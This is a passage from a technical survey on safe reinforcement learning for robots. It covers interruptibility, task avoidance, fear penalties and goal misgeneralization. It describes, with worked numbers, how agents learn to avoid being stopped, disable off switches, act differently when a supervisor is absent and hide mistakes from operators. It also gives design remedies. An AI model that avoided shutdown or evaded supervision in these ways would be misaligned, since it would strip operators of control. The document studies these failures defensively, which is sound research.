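λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty. In the hill game, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. Showing the ordinary learner its past catastrophes more often did not help, so the warning zone before the catastrophe seems to matter.

This zone can be too narrow. When the task was to balance a pole on a cart, some agents with a five-step zone kept failing because five steps before the fall was already too late. The team widened the zone to 20 steps. But a wider zone is more likely to cover states the robot must pass through to do its task. Lipton and colleagues prove that if each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a share ε of its time in the zone, the fear penalty lowers the average reward per step by at most λε. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, that is only 0.005. But a packing arm has to grip every jar, and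 the steps just before a good grip look much like those just before a crushed jar. If gripping takes up 10% of its time and λ is 40, as in the hill game, the bound is 4. Rewards are at most 1, so no policy can lose that much and the bound guarantees nothing. The arm may then do best by leaving the jars alone.

A fear signal that never drops to zero acts as a penalty on every step, which can make ending the attempt early the best policy. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, tested such a signal on a simulated walk. Attempts averaged 61 steps with the signal and 115 without it, because the agent walked into the danger sooner. Their own method applies the penalty only when the fear signal is above a threshold. They report that a low threshold keeps the agent safer but further from its goal. This is plausible, but the experiment is weak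 evidence for it because every version rarely reached the goal.

### What later work found

Later methods learn a safety filter from camera images or infer the limits from safe demonstrations, and many of them also block too wide a range of situations. A filter can only separate situations that its image encoder represents differently. If a safe grip and a crushing grip look the same to the encoder, a filter tuned to let few failures through has to block both, as *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) explains. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), an existing type of filter prevented spills but also kept a robot arm from lifting the bag.

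Limits inferred from demonstrations can be too wide for another reason. According to *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025), such methods recover not only the failures but all the states from which the robot can no longer avoid failing, such as a dive too fast to brake from. This larger set is right for the robot that gave the demonstrations, but it would probably be too wide for an arm with better brakes and too narrow for one with a heavier gripper.

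A robot can commit few safety violations and still fail its task. In one simulated task in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), an earlier method called VICRL cut violations by 88%, but its reward fell to −14.12 and it failed the task. The paper's own method, SafeQIL, had a final reward of −3.81.

Robots can also still forget how to act safely when they learn a new task. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) moved a simulated robot from turning a tap to pressing a button, with the same definition of safety for both. Safety violations rose sharply under CPO, a standard algorithm for learning with safety limits. Safe EWC, which also protects what the network has already learned, avoided the rise but probably lost some performance as a result. *SafeAdapt* (2026) instead looks for a region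 of network settings in which every policy is provably safe on the old task, and keeps later training inside it. The proof doesn't cover new hazards in the new task.

### Signs of task avoidance

The clearest sign that a robot is avoiding the task is that interventions and completed jobs fall together. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) captures this with *safe task success*, which counts only attempts that are completed and safe throughout. It has to be calculated as a percentage of all the jobs the robot was given, including those it didn't attempt. Suppose the arm used to pack 80 of 100 jars and break 20. After training it packs 60, breaks none and leaves 40 on the belt. Safe task success has dropped from 80% to 60%, but it would appear to have risen to 100% if we counted only the jars the arm touched. Like the limit on the penalty, this figure should be calculated separately for each type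 of job.

Some signs that a robot is avoiding the task are visible on video. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes robots that jitter in front of an obstacle because a fixed plan drives them forward while the filter holds them back. *Escaping Offline Pessimism* (2026) describes "degenerate parking", in which an agent moves to the edge of the region it knows to be safe and stays there. If more attempts run out of time and fewer end in an error, that also suggests the robot is avoiding the task.

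### Remedies, in order

The cheapest fixes come first:

1. Check the records. Make sure that stops don't count as terminal, remove the penalty from stops that had nothing to do with the robot, and compare the penalty with its limit for each type of job.
2. Add a reward for finishing the job, if anyone can judge success, and check that it has enough influence on training. When Zhang and colleagues used a standard setting that limits the effect of large surprises, their reward of 10 for success spread too slowly through the value estimates. The success rate fell by 30.7%, and so did the number of safety violations, because the robot had become too cautious to make progress.
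3. If there is no usable task reward, hold the policy close to a prior, as RIFT does. The prior should be an earlier version that still attempted the neglected jobs.
4. Make the interventions more informative. Give the operator a hand controller and ask her to step in when the arm idles in front of a jar.
5. If a filter or fear model is blocking good actions, record safe attempts that come close to the danger, and add a sensor if the camera can't tell the two apart. A force reading may separate a firm grip from a crushing one.
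6. Once the robot does the whole job again, keep the recordings of past mistakes in the training data permanently, and repeat the tests for old mistakes after every update, including updates meant for a different task.

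## Keeping the robot from learning to avoid being stopped

A robot can learn to avoid being stopped even if its task reward is correct and nobody penalises it for stops. Orseau and Armstrong illustrate this with a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for going outside to fetch a box. But it rains half the time, and then the operator shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward for the trip.

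Going out earns no reward by itself, so its value depends on what the learner expects to happen next. On a dry trip, the robot fetches a box, which is worth 1. On a rainy trip, the next executed action is shutting down, which is worth 0. Sarsa uses the executed action in its target. Q-learning uses the best action available outside, which is still fetching a box. Ignoring the discount, the value of going out is:

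Sarsa: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

Q-learning: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1

Sorting is worth 0.6, so the Sarsa robot stays in and the Q-learning robot goes out.

The Q-learning robot gets less reward. As long as the operator keeps stopping it in the rain, its trips average a reward of 0.5, and it would get more by sorting boxes. Orseau and Armstrong still want the robot to go out, because they regard the stops as external to the task. They think the robot should act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. This makes sense if the stops are temporary, for instance if the robot will get a rain cover next month. If the stops are permanent, the operator may prefer a robot that stays in when it rains.

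### What safe interruptibility requires

Orseau and Armstrong treat a stop as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, not as an event in its surroundings. The log then looks as if the robot had chosen to hold still. The robot's behaviour becomes a mixture:

πθ(a | s) = θ I(s) πstop(a | s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a | s)

Here I(s) marks the situations that call for an interruption, πstop is what the robot does during one, and π is its own policy. The new element is θ (theta), the probability that an interruption takes effect once the operator presses the button.

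A learner is *safely interruptible* if its own policy π approaches the best policy for the uninterrupted task, whatever the rule for interrupting and whatever the robot does when interrupted. It only has to do this for some schedule of θ that rises to 1. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning qualifies under these conditions:

- The numbers of states and actions are finite, and the robot can get from any state to any other.
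- Rewards stay within fixed limits.
- The learning steps shrink over time, but slowly enough that the learner can still correct any early error.
- The robot tries every action in every state infinitely often, despite the interruptions, while its own policy settles on the actions with the highest Q-values.
- θ rises to 1 slowly enough to leave room for those tries.

The last condition means that some interruptions have to fail during learning. If the operator always stops the robot in a certain state, the robot never tries other actions there and can't learn what they would lead to. In one of the paper's schedules, with its constant set to 1, the probability θ that an interruption succeeds is 1 − 1/√n after n visits to a state. One interruption in ten still fails after 100 visits, and one in a hundred after 10,000.

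An emergency stop has to work every time, so the robot has to get the missing experience elsewhere. In the warehouse, it gets that experience on the dry trips. For situations that always lead to a stop, *AI Safety Gridworlds* mentions a proposal to let the interrupted episode continue in simulation.

The guarantee also applies only to the behaviour the robot eventually learns, so a robot could avoid stops for a long time before the bias disappears. But a capable robot won't necessarily learn to avoid being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker version of the guarantee for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate.

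### Why the next action matters more than the type of algorithm

*AI Safety Gridworlds* attributed the difference between Sarsa and Q-learning to Sarsa being on-policy and Q-learning being off-policy. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that this explanation is wrong.

"How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified" models a robot whose actions can be overridden as a *modified-action Markov decision process*. This adds to the usual states, actions and rewards a rule P(a | π, s), which gives the probability that the robot executes action a in state s when its policy is π. The *virtual policy* is what the robot would do by itself, and the *empirical policy* is what it ends up doing. The rule can describe an operator's stop, a worn motor or a controller that limits the arm's speed.

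Sarsa can use either policy to pick the next action in its target:

Empirical Sarsa: r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the robot executed next

Virtual Sarsa: r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is an action drawn from the robot's own policy

Both versions are on-policy, but Virtual Sarsa learns the same final values as Q-learning because the rule P doesn't appear in either algorithm's target. (Orseau and Armstrong had already proposed the same change under the name Safe Sarsa.) In the warehouse, Virtual Sarsa would also assign going out a value of 1 once it had learned to fetch boxes.

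Langlois and Everitt tested these learners on two small grid environments from AI Safety Gridworlds. In the *off-switch* environment, the agent has to cross a warehouse to a goal. It receives a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and −1 for each step. Halfway there, it passes through a corridor where an interruption holds it in place half the time. An interrupted episode runs to the 100-step limit, for a return of −100. The agent can disable the interruptions by taking a slightly longer path over a button.

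In the *whisky* environment, the agent passes a flask of whisky on its way to the goal. Drinking the whisky earns a small reward (5 in the original version) but makes about nine in ten of the agent's later actions random, so the agent takes much longer to reach the goal. Drinking represents anything a robot might do that damages its control over its own actions.

They also included an evolution strategy, a method that tries out whole policies and keeps the ones with the highest total reward.

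| Learner | What it uses to judge the future | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Best action by its own estimates | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Action from its own policy | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Action it executed | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Total reward of the whole policy | Yes | No |

No learner handled both interruptions and damage correctly. The ones that ignore interruptions also ignore damage to themselves, because they learn as if neither would stop them from carrying out their best plan. Virtual Sarsa's result is slightly less secure than it looks in the table, because its probability of disabling the switch rose again at the end of training. Langlois and Everitt think this is probably because they kept the learning rate fixed, which made training unstable.

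The table doesn't show that Empirical Sarsa accounts for later interventions but not for one on its current action. It would avoid a corridor where stops are common, but once there it wouldn't change an action just because that action triggers a stop. A learner that maximises total reward, such as the evolution strategy, can learn to avoid both the corridor and the action.

None of this settles whether policy-gradient methods learn to avoid being stopped. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient method, in a further environment. It behaved differently from all the other methods, and they left the explanation to future work. PPO is also a policy-gradient method, so engineers who train a robot with it can't assume that the robot won't learn to avoid being stopped.

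### How to record a stop

Designers rarely choose a learning algorithm for how it responds to stops, but small decisions about how trips are logged can also affect whether the robot learns to avoid being stopped. In the table, the warehouse robot uses Q-learning throughout, and only the record of the rainy trips changes. The first row is Orseau and Armstrong's result, and the other figures are inferences from the same update rule.

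| Record of a rainy trip | Q-learning's value for going out |
|---|---|
| The executed action, "shut down", as a step of its own | 1 |
| The intended action, "fetch a box", with no box delivered | 0.5 |
| Going out as the last step of the episode | 0.5 |
| "Shut down" as a step of its own, with −1 on the step before | 0.5 |
| "Shut down" as a step of its own, with a target that adds up two actual rewards | 0.5 |

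In every row but the first, the robot would stay inside.

**Intended or executed action.** If the log shows "fetch a box" on rainy trips too, fetching a box seems to fail half the time, and its value falls to 0.5. "AI Safety Gridworlds" reports this problem with Rainbow, a deep-learning version of Q-learning. Rainbow ignored the off switch only after its code was changed to learn from the executed action instead of the proposed one. A2C, an on-policy method, learned to press the button.

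The opposite choice is better for hardware faults. Suppose the packing arm can save time by squeezing jars hard, but this wears out the gripper motor until the gripper slips open on most grips. If the log records each slip as the action "open the gripper", Q-learning will value future actions as if the arm could still grip next time. If the log records the command "grip" and shows that the jar fell, the arm can learn that gripping fails with a worn motor and that the motor is worth protecting. Langlois and Everitt point out that an experimenter can get the right behaviour in both of their environments by treating interruptions as changes to the action and damage as part of the world. Storing both the commanded action and the executed one lets the experimenter decide later which to use for learning.

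**Ending the episode or pausing it.** Recording going out as the last step of the episode marks the stop as terminal, so the target for going out on a rainy day is 0. Richard Möhn tried something similar in a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, where the episode ended whenever the cart moved more than one unit to the right. The cart's average position then shifted left, from −0.07 to −0.16 with Q-learning and from −0.06 to −0.12 with Sarsa. These shifts are small compared with the cart's normal movement, and Möhn considers the experiment inconclusive, but they are in the expected direction. They also show why it is risky to say simply that "Q-learning is safely interruptible", since a stop that ends the episode isn't an interruption in Orseau and Armstrong's sense.

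**Penalty or no penalty.** RLIF puts a reward of −1 on the step before each intervention. On a rainy trip, Q-learning's target for going out is then −1 + 1 = 0, and on a dry trip it is still 1:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1 + 1) = 0.5

Q-learning now gives the same answer that ordinary Sarsa gave without a penalty. RLIF is meant to make the robot avoid interventions, so this isn't a flaw, but RLIF does lose the indifference to interventions of the off-policy algorithm it builds on. With a penalty of p, going out is worth 1 − 0.5p, so the robot stays in once p exceeds 0.8. With a penalty of 0.01, the robot would still go out, but it would have a reason to disable a stop button if it could do so without losing other reward.

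A penalty that applies only under supervision can also teach a robot to behave differently when no one is watching. The *absent-supervisor* environment from AI Safety Gridworlds penalises a shortcut only while a supervisor is present. Both the Rainbow and A2C agents learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was away.

Many learners add up several actual rewards before they use an estimated value, because this spreads information faster. For the warehouse robot, a target with two actual rewards includes the 0 that it earned while shut down, so the average falls to 0.5. AI Safety Gridworlds avoided such targets for this reason. When Rainbow's targets included three actual rewards, it quickly learned to avoid the whisky, which showed that it was no longer ignoring changes to its actions. An engineer who wants longer targets could probably end the sum just before each stop and use the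 estimated value from there.

By the same reasoning, stops affect what a method learns if it trains on complete recorded returns, as RECAP's value function does. If operators often cut a certain job short for their own reasons, the value function will rate that job as less promising than it is.

### How HIL-SERL compares with the theory

HIL-SERL, the method in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, comes close to the safe version. Its learning target takes the next action from the robot's own policy, as Virtual Sarsa's does. It logs the operator's movements as executed actions and does not penalize interventions. In theory, the robot therefore has no reason to avoid takeovers.

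But the proofs don't cover HIL-SERL. They assume unlimited practice and a table with a separate entry for every state and action, while HIL-SERL uses neural networks on camera images and usually trains for an hour or two. A network adjusts its estimates for many similar states at once, so frequent interventions in one place can distort its estimates elsewhere. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues warn in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that a network may fit too closely to the states that interruptions push it into. They suggest training more often on experience from long after the last interruption. HIL-SERL does roughly the opposite, since human data makes up at least half of every batch.

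Robots trained with HIL-SERL might also learn to seek interventions, because a rescue can inflate the value of the mistake that led to it. Safe interruptibility rules this out too. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) criticizes HIL-SERL and similar methods for treating all steps of rescued runs alike. If the value estimates were exact, the update would prevent the problem, since a rescue would add value only to the extent that the robot's own policy could repeat it.

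The protection for takeovers does not by itself cover a plain stop, because it depends on an operator who steers the arm and then hands control back. If the log marks an emergency stop as terminal, the arm has an incentive to avoid stops but not takeovers.

### Deleting interrupted runs

Deleting every run that contains an interruption, so that the robot can't learn to avoid interruptions, can teach it to prefer a worse action. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example in which the better of two actions is worth 1/2 and the worse one 1/3, ignoring the discount. The worse action sometimes leads to a state where an interruption always follows. Deleting those episodes leaves only the action's good outcomes, so its estimated value rises to 2/3. The learner then prefers it, which causes more interruptions.

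The same could happen to the packing arm. Suppose a fast swing packs the jar six times in ten and tips it four times in ten, and the operator stops the arm whenever a jar tips. A careful swing packs the jar eight times in ten and otherwise runs out of time:

| | All runs | Interrupted runs deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Fast swing | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Careful swing | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Deleting the interrupted runs makes the fast swing look perfect. More data won't correct this, because every new failure disappears from the log too.

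Deleting the rainy trips would do no harm in the warehouse, because the rain doesn't depend on anything the robot does. In general, deletion is safe only if the stops are unrelated to how the robot's actions turn out. This is usually true when an operator stops the arm to let a colleague pass, but never when the operator stops it because a jar has tipped.

### When several robots affect one another

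A robot can also learn from interruptions to another robot. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars down, but he doesn't dare brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car loses a little reward for following too closely but gains more by going faster, so it learns to tailgate. Adam can still brake, but he is now afraid to, even when there is snow on the road.

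Nobody ever interrupted Bob's car, so making each car safely interruptible by itself doesn't help. The result depends on how much each learner knows about the others. Suppose two robot arms have to lift a crate together, and the operator holds one of them still. The other arm lifts alone and earns no reward. If its log contains only its own actions, the log shows no reason for the failure, and the arm learns a lower value for lifting. El Mhamdi and colleagues use a similar two-player game to prove that Q-learning is no longer safely interruptible in this situation.

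If each arm's log includes the actions of both, the learner can distinguish "lift while the other arm lifts" from "lift while the other arm holds still". El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that, with enough exploration, this makes Q-learning's updates independent of the interruptions again. The drawback is the number of combinations, since four arms with ten actions each have 10,000 joint actions.

A simpler solution is to signal every robot whenever the operator interrupts any of them, and to delete those steps from all the logs. Deleting whole runs doesn't work, but deleting only the interrupted steps does if, as El Mhamdi and colleagues assume, an interruption depends on the situation and the action but not on how that step turns out. The remaining steps then still contain good and bad outcomes in the right proportions. In practice, if an arm tips a jar and the operator then halts the arm,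 the log should keep the step on which the jar tipped and drop only the steps on which she held the arm.

The share of deleted steps grows quickly with the number of robots. If the operator independently interrupts each robot on 5% of steps, the share of steps without any interruption is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% for ten robots and 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8% for fifty. It makes sense to send the signal only to robots that work on the same objects. Robots that share a policy but work at separate tables don't need it, because a stop at one table doesn't change what happens at another.

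### Learning from a parent's preferences

Another approach is to train the robot without a total reward to maximise, since an interruption could reduce that total. *PARENTING* (Frye and Feige, 2019) trains an agent on the preferences of a human "parent". In an unfamiliar place, the agent pauses, proposes two actions and lets the parent choose one or reject both. In familiar places, it records short clips of its behaviour and asks the parent which of two is better. The policy learns directly to predict which action the parent prefers.

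If the parent chose one action at a time, the agent would be limited to what the parent can foresee. So once the agent has learned from single actions, it shows the parent clips of two steps, then three, and so on, and the parent only has to recognise the better result.

The method did well in simulation. In the off-switch environment, the agent learned from 50 questions, and in 100 repetitions it never learned to press the button. In the absent-supervisor environment, the parent gave feedback only while the supervisor was present. When the supervisor was away, the agent never took the forbidden shortcut in 100 repetitions, but in four it ran into a wall, apparently because the scene looked different. Asking first also made learning safer. In a grid surrounded by water, an agent with an ordinary reward drowned about 2,300 times before learning the best route. A cautious version of Parenting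 drowned 0.6 times on average and asked 49 questions.

The parent in these experiments was a program that knew the environment and always gave the right answer. Frye and Feige assume that a parent would never favour a clip in which the agent avoids an interruption. Such avoidance is easy to spot when the agent walks over a button. But an operator watching two clips of the packing arm might not notice that the carton's flap hides the gripper from her in one of them, and she might prefer that clip because it is faster.

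### Learning from interventions without avoiding stops

Teaching a robot to learn from corrections can conflict with making it indifferent to being stopped. An operator wants the arm to learn from a stop when it was gripping too hard, but not when she stopped it because a colleague was reaching into the carton. A fully indifferent learner learns from neither stop, so if the task reward doesn't account for cracked jars, the arm will keep gripping too hard however often she stops it.

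"The Off-Switch Game" suggests that a robot unsure of its reward has a reason to let people stop it, because the stop gives it information about that reward. But most robots are trained as if their reward were certain. For them, the practical solution is to use one signal to teach what they did wrong and to leave the stop itself out of the reward.

Res-HIL already treats the operator's actions and the timing of her interventions separately, though for a different purpose. The robot learns from her actions by imitation and from the timing through a penalty. Only the penalty gives the robot a reason to avoid interventions. Imitation doesn't compare returns, so the robot can't gain anything by preventing the correction. In the test by Iavorskaia and colleagues, the policy still learned most of the task without the penalty, though more slowly, so it may be practical to drop the penalty where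 the operator can show the robot what to do.

If she can't show it, the penalty should depend on the mistake and not on the stop. Suppose the arm can crush a jar in the operator's view or behind the flap of the carton:

| Penalty of 1 for | Crushing in view | Crushing behind the flap |
|---|---|---|
| Each stop | −1 | 0 |
| Each broken jar found in the finished carton | −1 | −1 |

If the arm is penalized for being stopped, it gains by hiding the mistake. Penalizing it for broken jars instead removes that incentive, and the arm isn't penalized for a stop that saves the jar. The inspector doesn't have to open every carton. AI Safety Gridworlds suggests random inspections as a way to make an agent behave as if the supervisor were always present. Checking one carton in ten with a penalty of 10 gives the same average penalty as checking all of them with a penalty of 1, as long as the arm can't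 tell which cartons the inspector will choose. Learning will be slower because the penalties are rarer and larger.

Giving the operator separate controls also helps. A red button could halt the arm without adding anything to the reward, a hand controller could record corrections, and another button could mark mistakes. This arrangement is an inference from the theory, and it relies on people using the right control in a hurry. A stop should therefore count as neutral until someone has reviewed the video and labelled the reason.

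### What the stop button itself can guarantee

Some protection doesn't depend on learning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility as human operators' ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, through mechanisms the agent can't tamper with. It advises developers to build these mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop. For the packing arm, this could mean placing a button out of its reach that cuts power to the motors and can't be overridden by software.

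The arm can't disable a button like this, but the warehouse robot avoided being shut down by staying indoors, without ever touching its button. Bob's car didn't touch Adam's brake either. A secure button must therefore be combined with a log and a reward that don't penalize stops.

Operators also need the robot to behave well after the stop, which Orseau and Armstrong's definition doesn't cover. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, studied simulated drones whose policies keep a memory of what they have observed. When a pilot or a safety system takes over, this memory records the results of manoeuvres that the policy didn't choose. The standard policy was more likely to collide with other aircraft after it regained control. Conrad and colleagues redesigned the network so that it also receives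 information about the interruption. Their best version had 74% fewer collisions after interruptions and did no worse on uninterrupted flights.

This shows that a robot can know about interruptions and still be indifferent to them. Its policy can receive a signal that someone else is in control while its reward stays the same. But the signal should cover only interruptions that have already begun, because a robot that can predict the next one has more opportunity to avoid it if its reward gives it a reason to.

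Planned stops are an exception. If the packing line halts every night at two, the arm should put its jar down beforehand instead of holding it in the air for an hour. Orseau and Armstrong note that a robot should prepare for such stops without resisting them, and that this may require a completely different solution. For a simple arm, the easiest solution is probably to have the control software send a "finish and put down" command a minute before the halt, with no learning involved.

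### Evidence from physical robots

There appears to be no documented case of a physical robot that learned from its reward to avoid being stopped without improving its behavior. The evidence that this can happen comes from proofs and simple simulations, such as the off-switch grid, the cart with the pole and the lander that hovered to avoid emergency stops. The closest physical example is the sidewalk robot that Kahn and colleagues trained to avoid disengagements. It controlled only its steering, so driving better was almost the only way it could avoid them.

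This is only mildly reassuring, because the problem has had little chance to appear. Most robot arms have no action that affects their stop button, and most experiments last a few hours on a single task. The problem would also be easy to miss, because researchers usually count a falling intervention rate as a success. To learn to avoid being stopped, the warehouse robot needed only a choice between two jobs and an operator who stopped one of them more often. Robots that choose among many jobs and keep learning for months will face such choices all the time.

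## Checking which goal the robot has learned

Suppose the operator stepped in 12 times per hundred jars last month and only 6 times this month, after another round of training. That could be mistake avoidance, task avoidance or interruption avoidance, or she may be watching less closely. Each explanation calls for its own measurement:

| Possible explanation | What to measure |
|---|---|
| The arm makes fewer mistakes | Whole jars packed per hour and broken jars found in finished cartons |
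| The arm attempts less | Jars offered, attempted and left on the belt, for each type of jar |
| The arm makes interventions harder | Broken jars with the operator present and apparently absent, and the time from pressing stop to standstill |
| The operator notices less | Mistakes that a second person finds in recorded runs, including runs without interventions |

Interventions should be counted per jar offered, because an arm can halve its interventions per hour just by working at half speed. Only the counts of completed and attempted jobs would have revealed that the simulated lander was hovering instead of landing.

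For the third row, the team can adapt the absent-supervisor test by having the operator watch by camera from another room during randomly chosen hours, with a working stop button. If more jars break while she seems to be away, how carefully the arm handles them depends on something connected with her presence. Choosing the hours at random keeps differences in light or jar type from explaining the result.

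Even an accurate intervention rate is a weak guide to a robot's skill. In the simulated bowl-placing task in *BEE*, the paper's method needed slightly more intervention during training than the competing method RLT (27.4% against 26.2%), but the policy it trained then succeeded more often without help (90% against 76.7%).

### When the operator notices less

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students search pictures of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and the other half received boards that a robot had apparently already inspected, with the defects it found marked in red. The robot's marks were correct for three blocks of 80 pictures, but in the fourth block it missed five defects. Students working alone found 4.2 of those five on average, while those checking after the robot found 3.3. Both groups uncovered nearly all of each board, so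 the students checking after the robot apparently looked at some defects without noticing them.

If an operator's attention slipped by the same amount, she would catch 66% of mistakes instead of 84%. For an arm that makes ten mistakes per hundred jars, interventions would fall 21%, from 8.4 to 6.6, even though the arm had not changed. The experiment used still pictures and only five missed defects, so the figure for a moving robot could be quite different.

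A real improvement in the robot can cause the lapse. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems, and that people in one experiment caught more failures when the system was less reliable. Long shifts make this worse, since several studies cited in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* found that people can't sustain efficient attention for hours.

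An operator may also intervene less because experience has taught them which wobbles the arm recovers from. In a field study of rail signallers, *Understanding Is Key* found that those who understood and trusted their automated system more tended to intervene less.

A second rater can help to settle this. The rater should watch a random sample of runs and mark mistakes without knowing where the operator stepped in, which means cutting each clip just before a takeover. Suppose the rater's marks show that she caught 85% of mistakes last month and 65% this month. Dividing the interventions by these shares gives an estimate of the mistakes per hundred jars:

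Last month: 12 / 0.85 ≈ 14

This month: 6 / 0.65 ≈ 9

The arm's mistakes fell by about a third, not by half. This estimate assumes that the rater misses nothing and that every intervention was for a mistake. A more direct check, if the operator agrees beforehand, is to have the arm occasionally drop an empty plastic jar and count how often she reacts.

### A correct reward and a wrong goal

An arm can pass all these checks and still have learned the wrong goal, if that goal and the right one have so far led to the same actions at work. The arm that learned to fill the left compartment is an example of this goal misgeneralization. Its figures would be perfect until the new cartons arrived.

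Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations in 2021. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. The training levels varied a great deal, but the coin was always at the far right. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it and continued skilfully to the end of the level.

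Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication by Shah and colleagues, scattering coins over the last fifth of each level was enough to teach the agent to find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) later described an agent that learned the right goal by continuing to learn in the changed levels, where it received no reward.

Another of the 2021 experiments shows why the reward alone can't prevent this. An agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Training hadn't settled whether colour or shape mattered, so this choice was a failure only if the designer wanted the agent to find lines rather than yellow things.

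The stand-in doesn't have to match the reward perfectly, either. In one maze, an agent earned points only for opening chests, and it needed a key for each one. It trained with twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests, it usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed its reward.

### What changed scenes reveal about VLAs

The standard test for VLAs is LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks on which many models succeed more than 95% of the time. But Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) found in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* that in six of the ten tasks in one part of LIBERO, the target object stands in the same place in all 50 starting scenes. In the other four, its position varies by at most 1.9 cm. The target positions also lie within 5 mm of those in the training demonstrations. A high score on these tasks therefore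 doesn't show whether a model has learned, for example, to pick up the soup or to reach for the place where the soup stands.

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested models by changing the objects, positions, instructions and surroundings in their tasks. Models that had scored above 90% fell to nearly zero when the positions or tasks changed, although π0.5, a VLA by Physical Intelligence, had the best result on changed positions at 38%. A robot told to pick up the salad dressing grasped a can of soup that stood where the bottle had been, closed its gripper on air when the bottle was gone, and made almost the same movements when the instruction was "xxx".

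In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) built 10,030 variants of a set of robot tasks, using seven kinds of change. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 97.1% of the time on the original tasks and 92.4% with new backgrounds, but only 59.7% with a moved camera and 37.2% when the arm started in a different pose. Training a version of this model on more than 20,000 varied recordings raised its overall success rate from 67.9% to 79.5%. Newer models do better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% across the variants, 2.1 points above π0.5.

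A high average on LIBERO-Plus still says little about the goal, because most of its changes leave the old movement correct or nearly so. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, therefore separate *nuisance* changes, after which the same action is still right, from *counterfactual* changes, which require a different one. These are the average success rates over four groups of LIBERO-PRO tasks for π0.5 and another VLA, GR00T-N1.7:

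| Change | Kind | π0.5 | GR00T-N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96% | 93% |
| Instruction reworded | Nuisance | 96% | 92% |
| Object looks different | Nuisance | 87% | 77% |
| Objects swap places | Counterfactual | 27% | 1% |
| New target or action | Counterfactual | 26% | 20% |

Chen and colleagues first had to correct the LIBERO-PRO test. Its original program read the instruction from a file name, so the robot received the old instruction but was scored on the new task. The correction raised π0.5's score on new tasks from 4% to 26%, according to a re-evaluation cited in *RageVLA* (2026). Part of the early collapse therefore came from this error. The tests with swapped objects needed no new instruction, so the error doesn't explain their scores, which are still low.

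Failed runs usually followed a familiar behaviour from training. Chen and colleagues labelled 381 runs of π0.5 in changed scenes. Of these, 69% followed such a behaviour, 27% did roughly what the change required, and 4% were chaotic. In nine runs, they swapped the named object with another, then moved that other object 10 cm. Each time, the arm followed the wrong object to its new place, so the robot was using its camera to guide the hand but not to choose what to pick up.

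VLAs can evidently use instructions to choose among familiar tasks. Ide and colleagues tested models on ten tasks that share one scene, giving each robot the instruction for a different task from the one the test had set up. The models completed the requested task in 76% to 99% of runs and the original one in none. Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on another group of tasks with a blank instruction as with the real one, but the scene alone shows which task to do in that group, so the result doesn't show that VLAs ignore language. VLAs have much more trouble when an instruction and a scene together call for something they haven't practised.

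The most worrying result for a robot that keeps learning at work is that further training can make it fail more often when its target has moved. Ide and colleagues trained π0.5 further on single LIBERO tasks, then tested it with the target 4 to 12 cm from its usual place. On one task, success stayed at 100% in the usual place but fell from 93.3% to 34.7% in the new places. The extra demonstrations for that task came from a script. With the benchmark's own human demonstrations, the average loss was only 6.6 points, so the damage depends a lot on the training data.

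Varied training data can help a robot succeed in new positions. Chen and colleagues trained one policy for a real robot arm on 400 demonstrations in a single layout, and another on 400 spread over four layouts. In positions that neither set contained, the first policy succeeded in 3 of 40 trials and the second in 30. Training on matched examples, which had the same instruction but required different movements, raised the number of successes to 35.

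### Designing a test that separates two goals

A trial can separate two goals only if they predict different behaviour. For an intended goal and a rival:

odds after the trial = odds before × P(behaviour | intended goal) / P(behaviour | rival goal)

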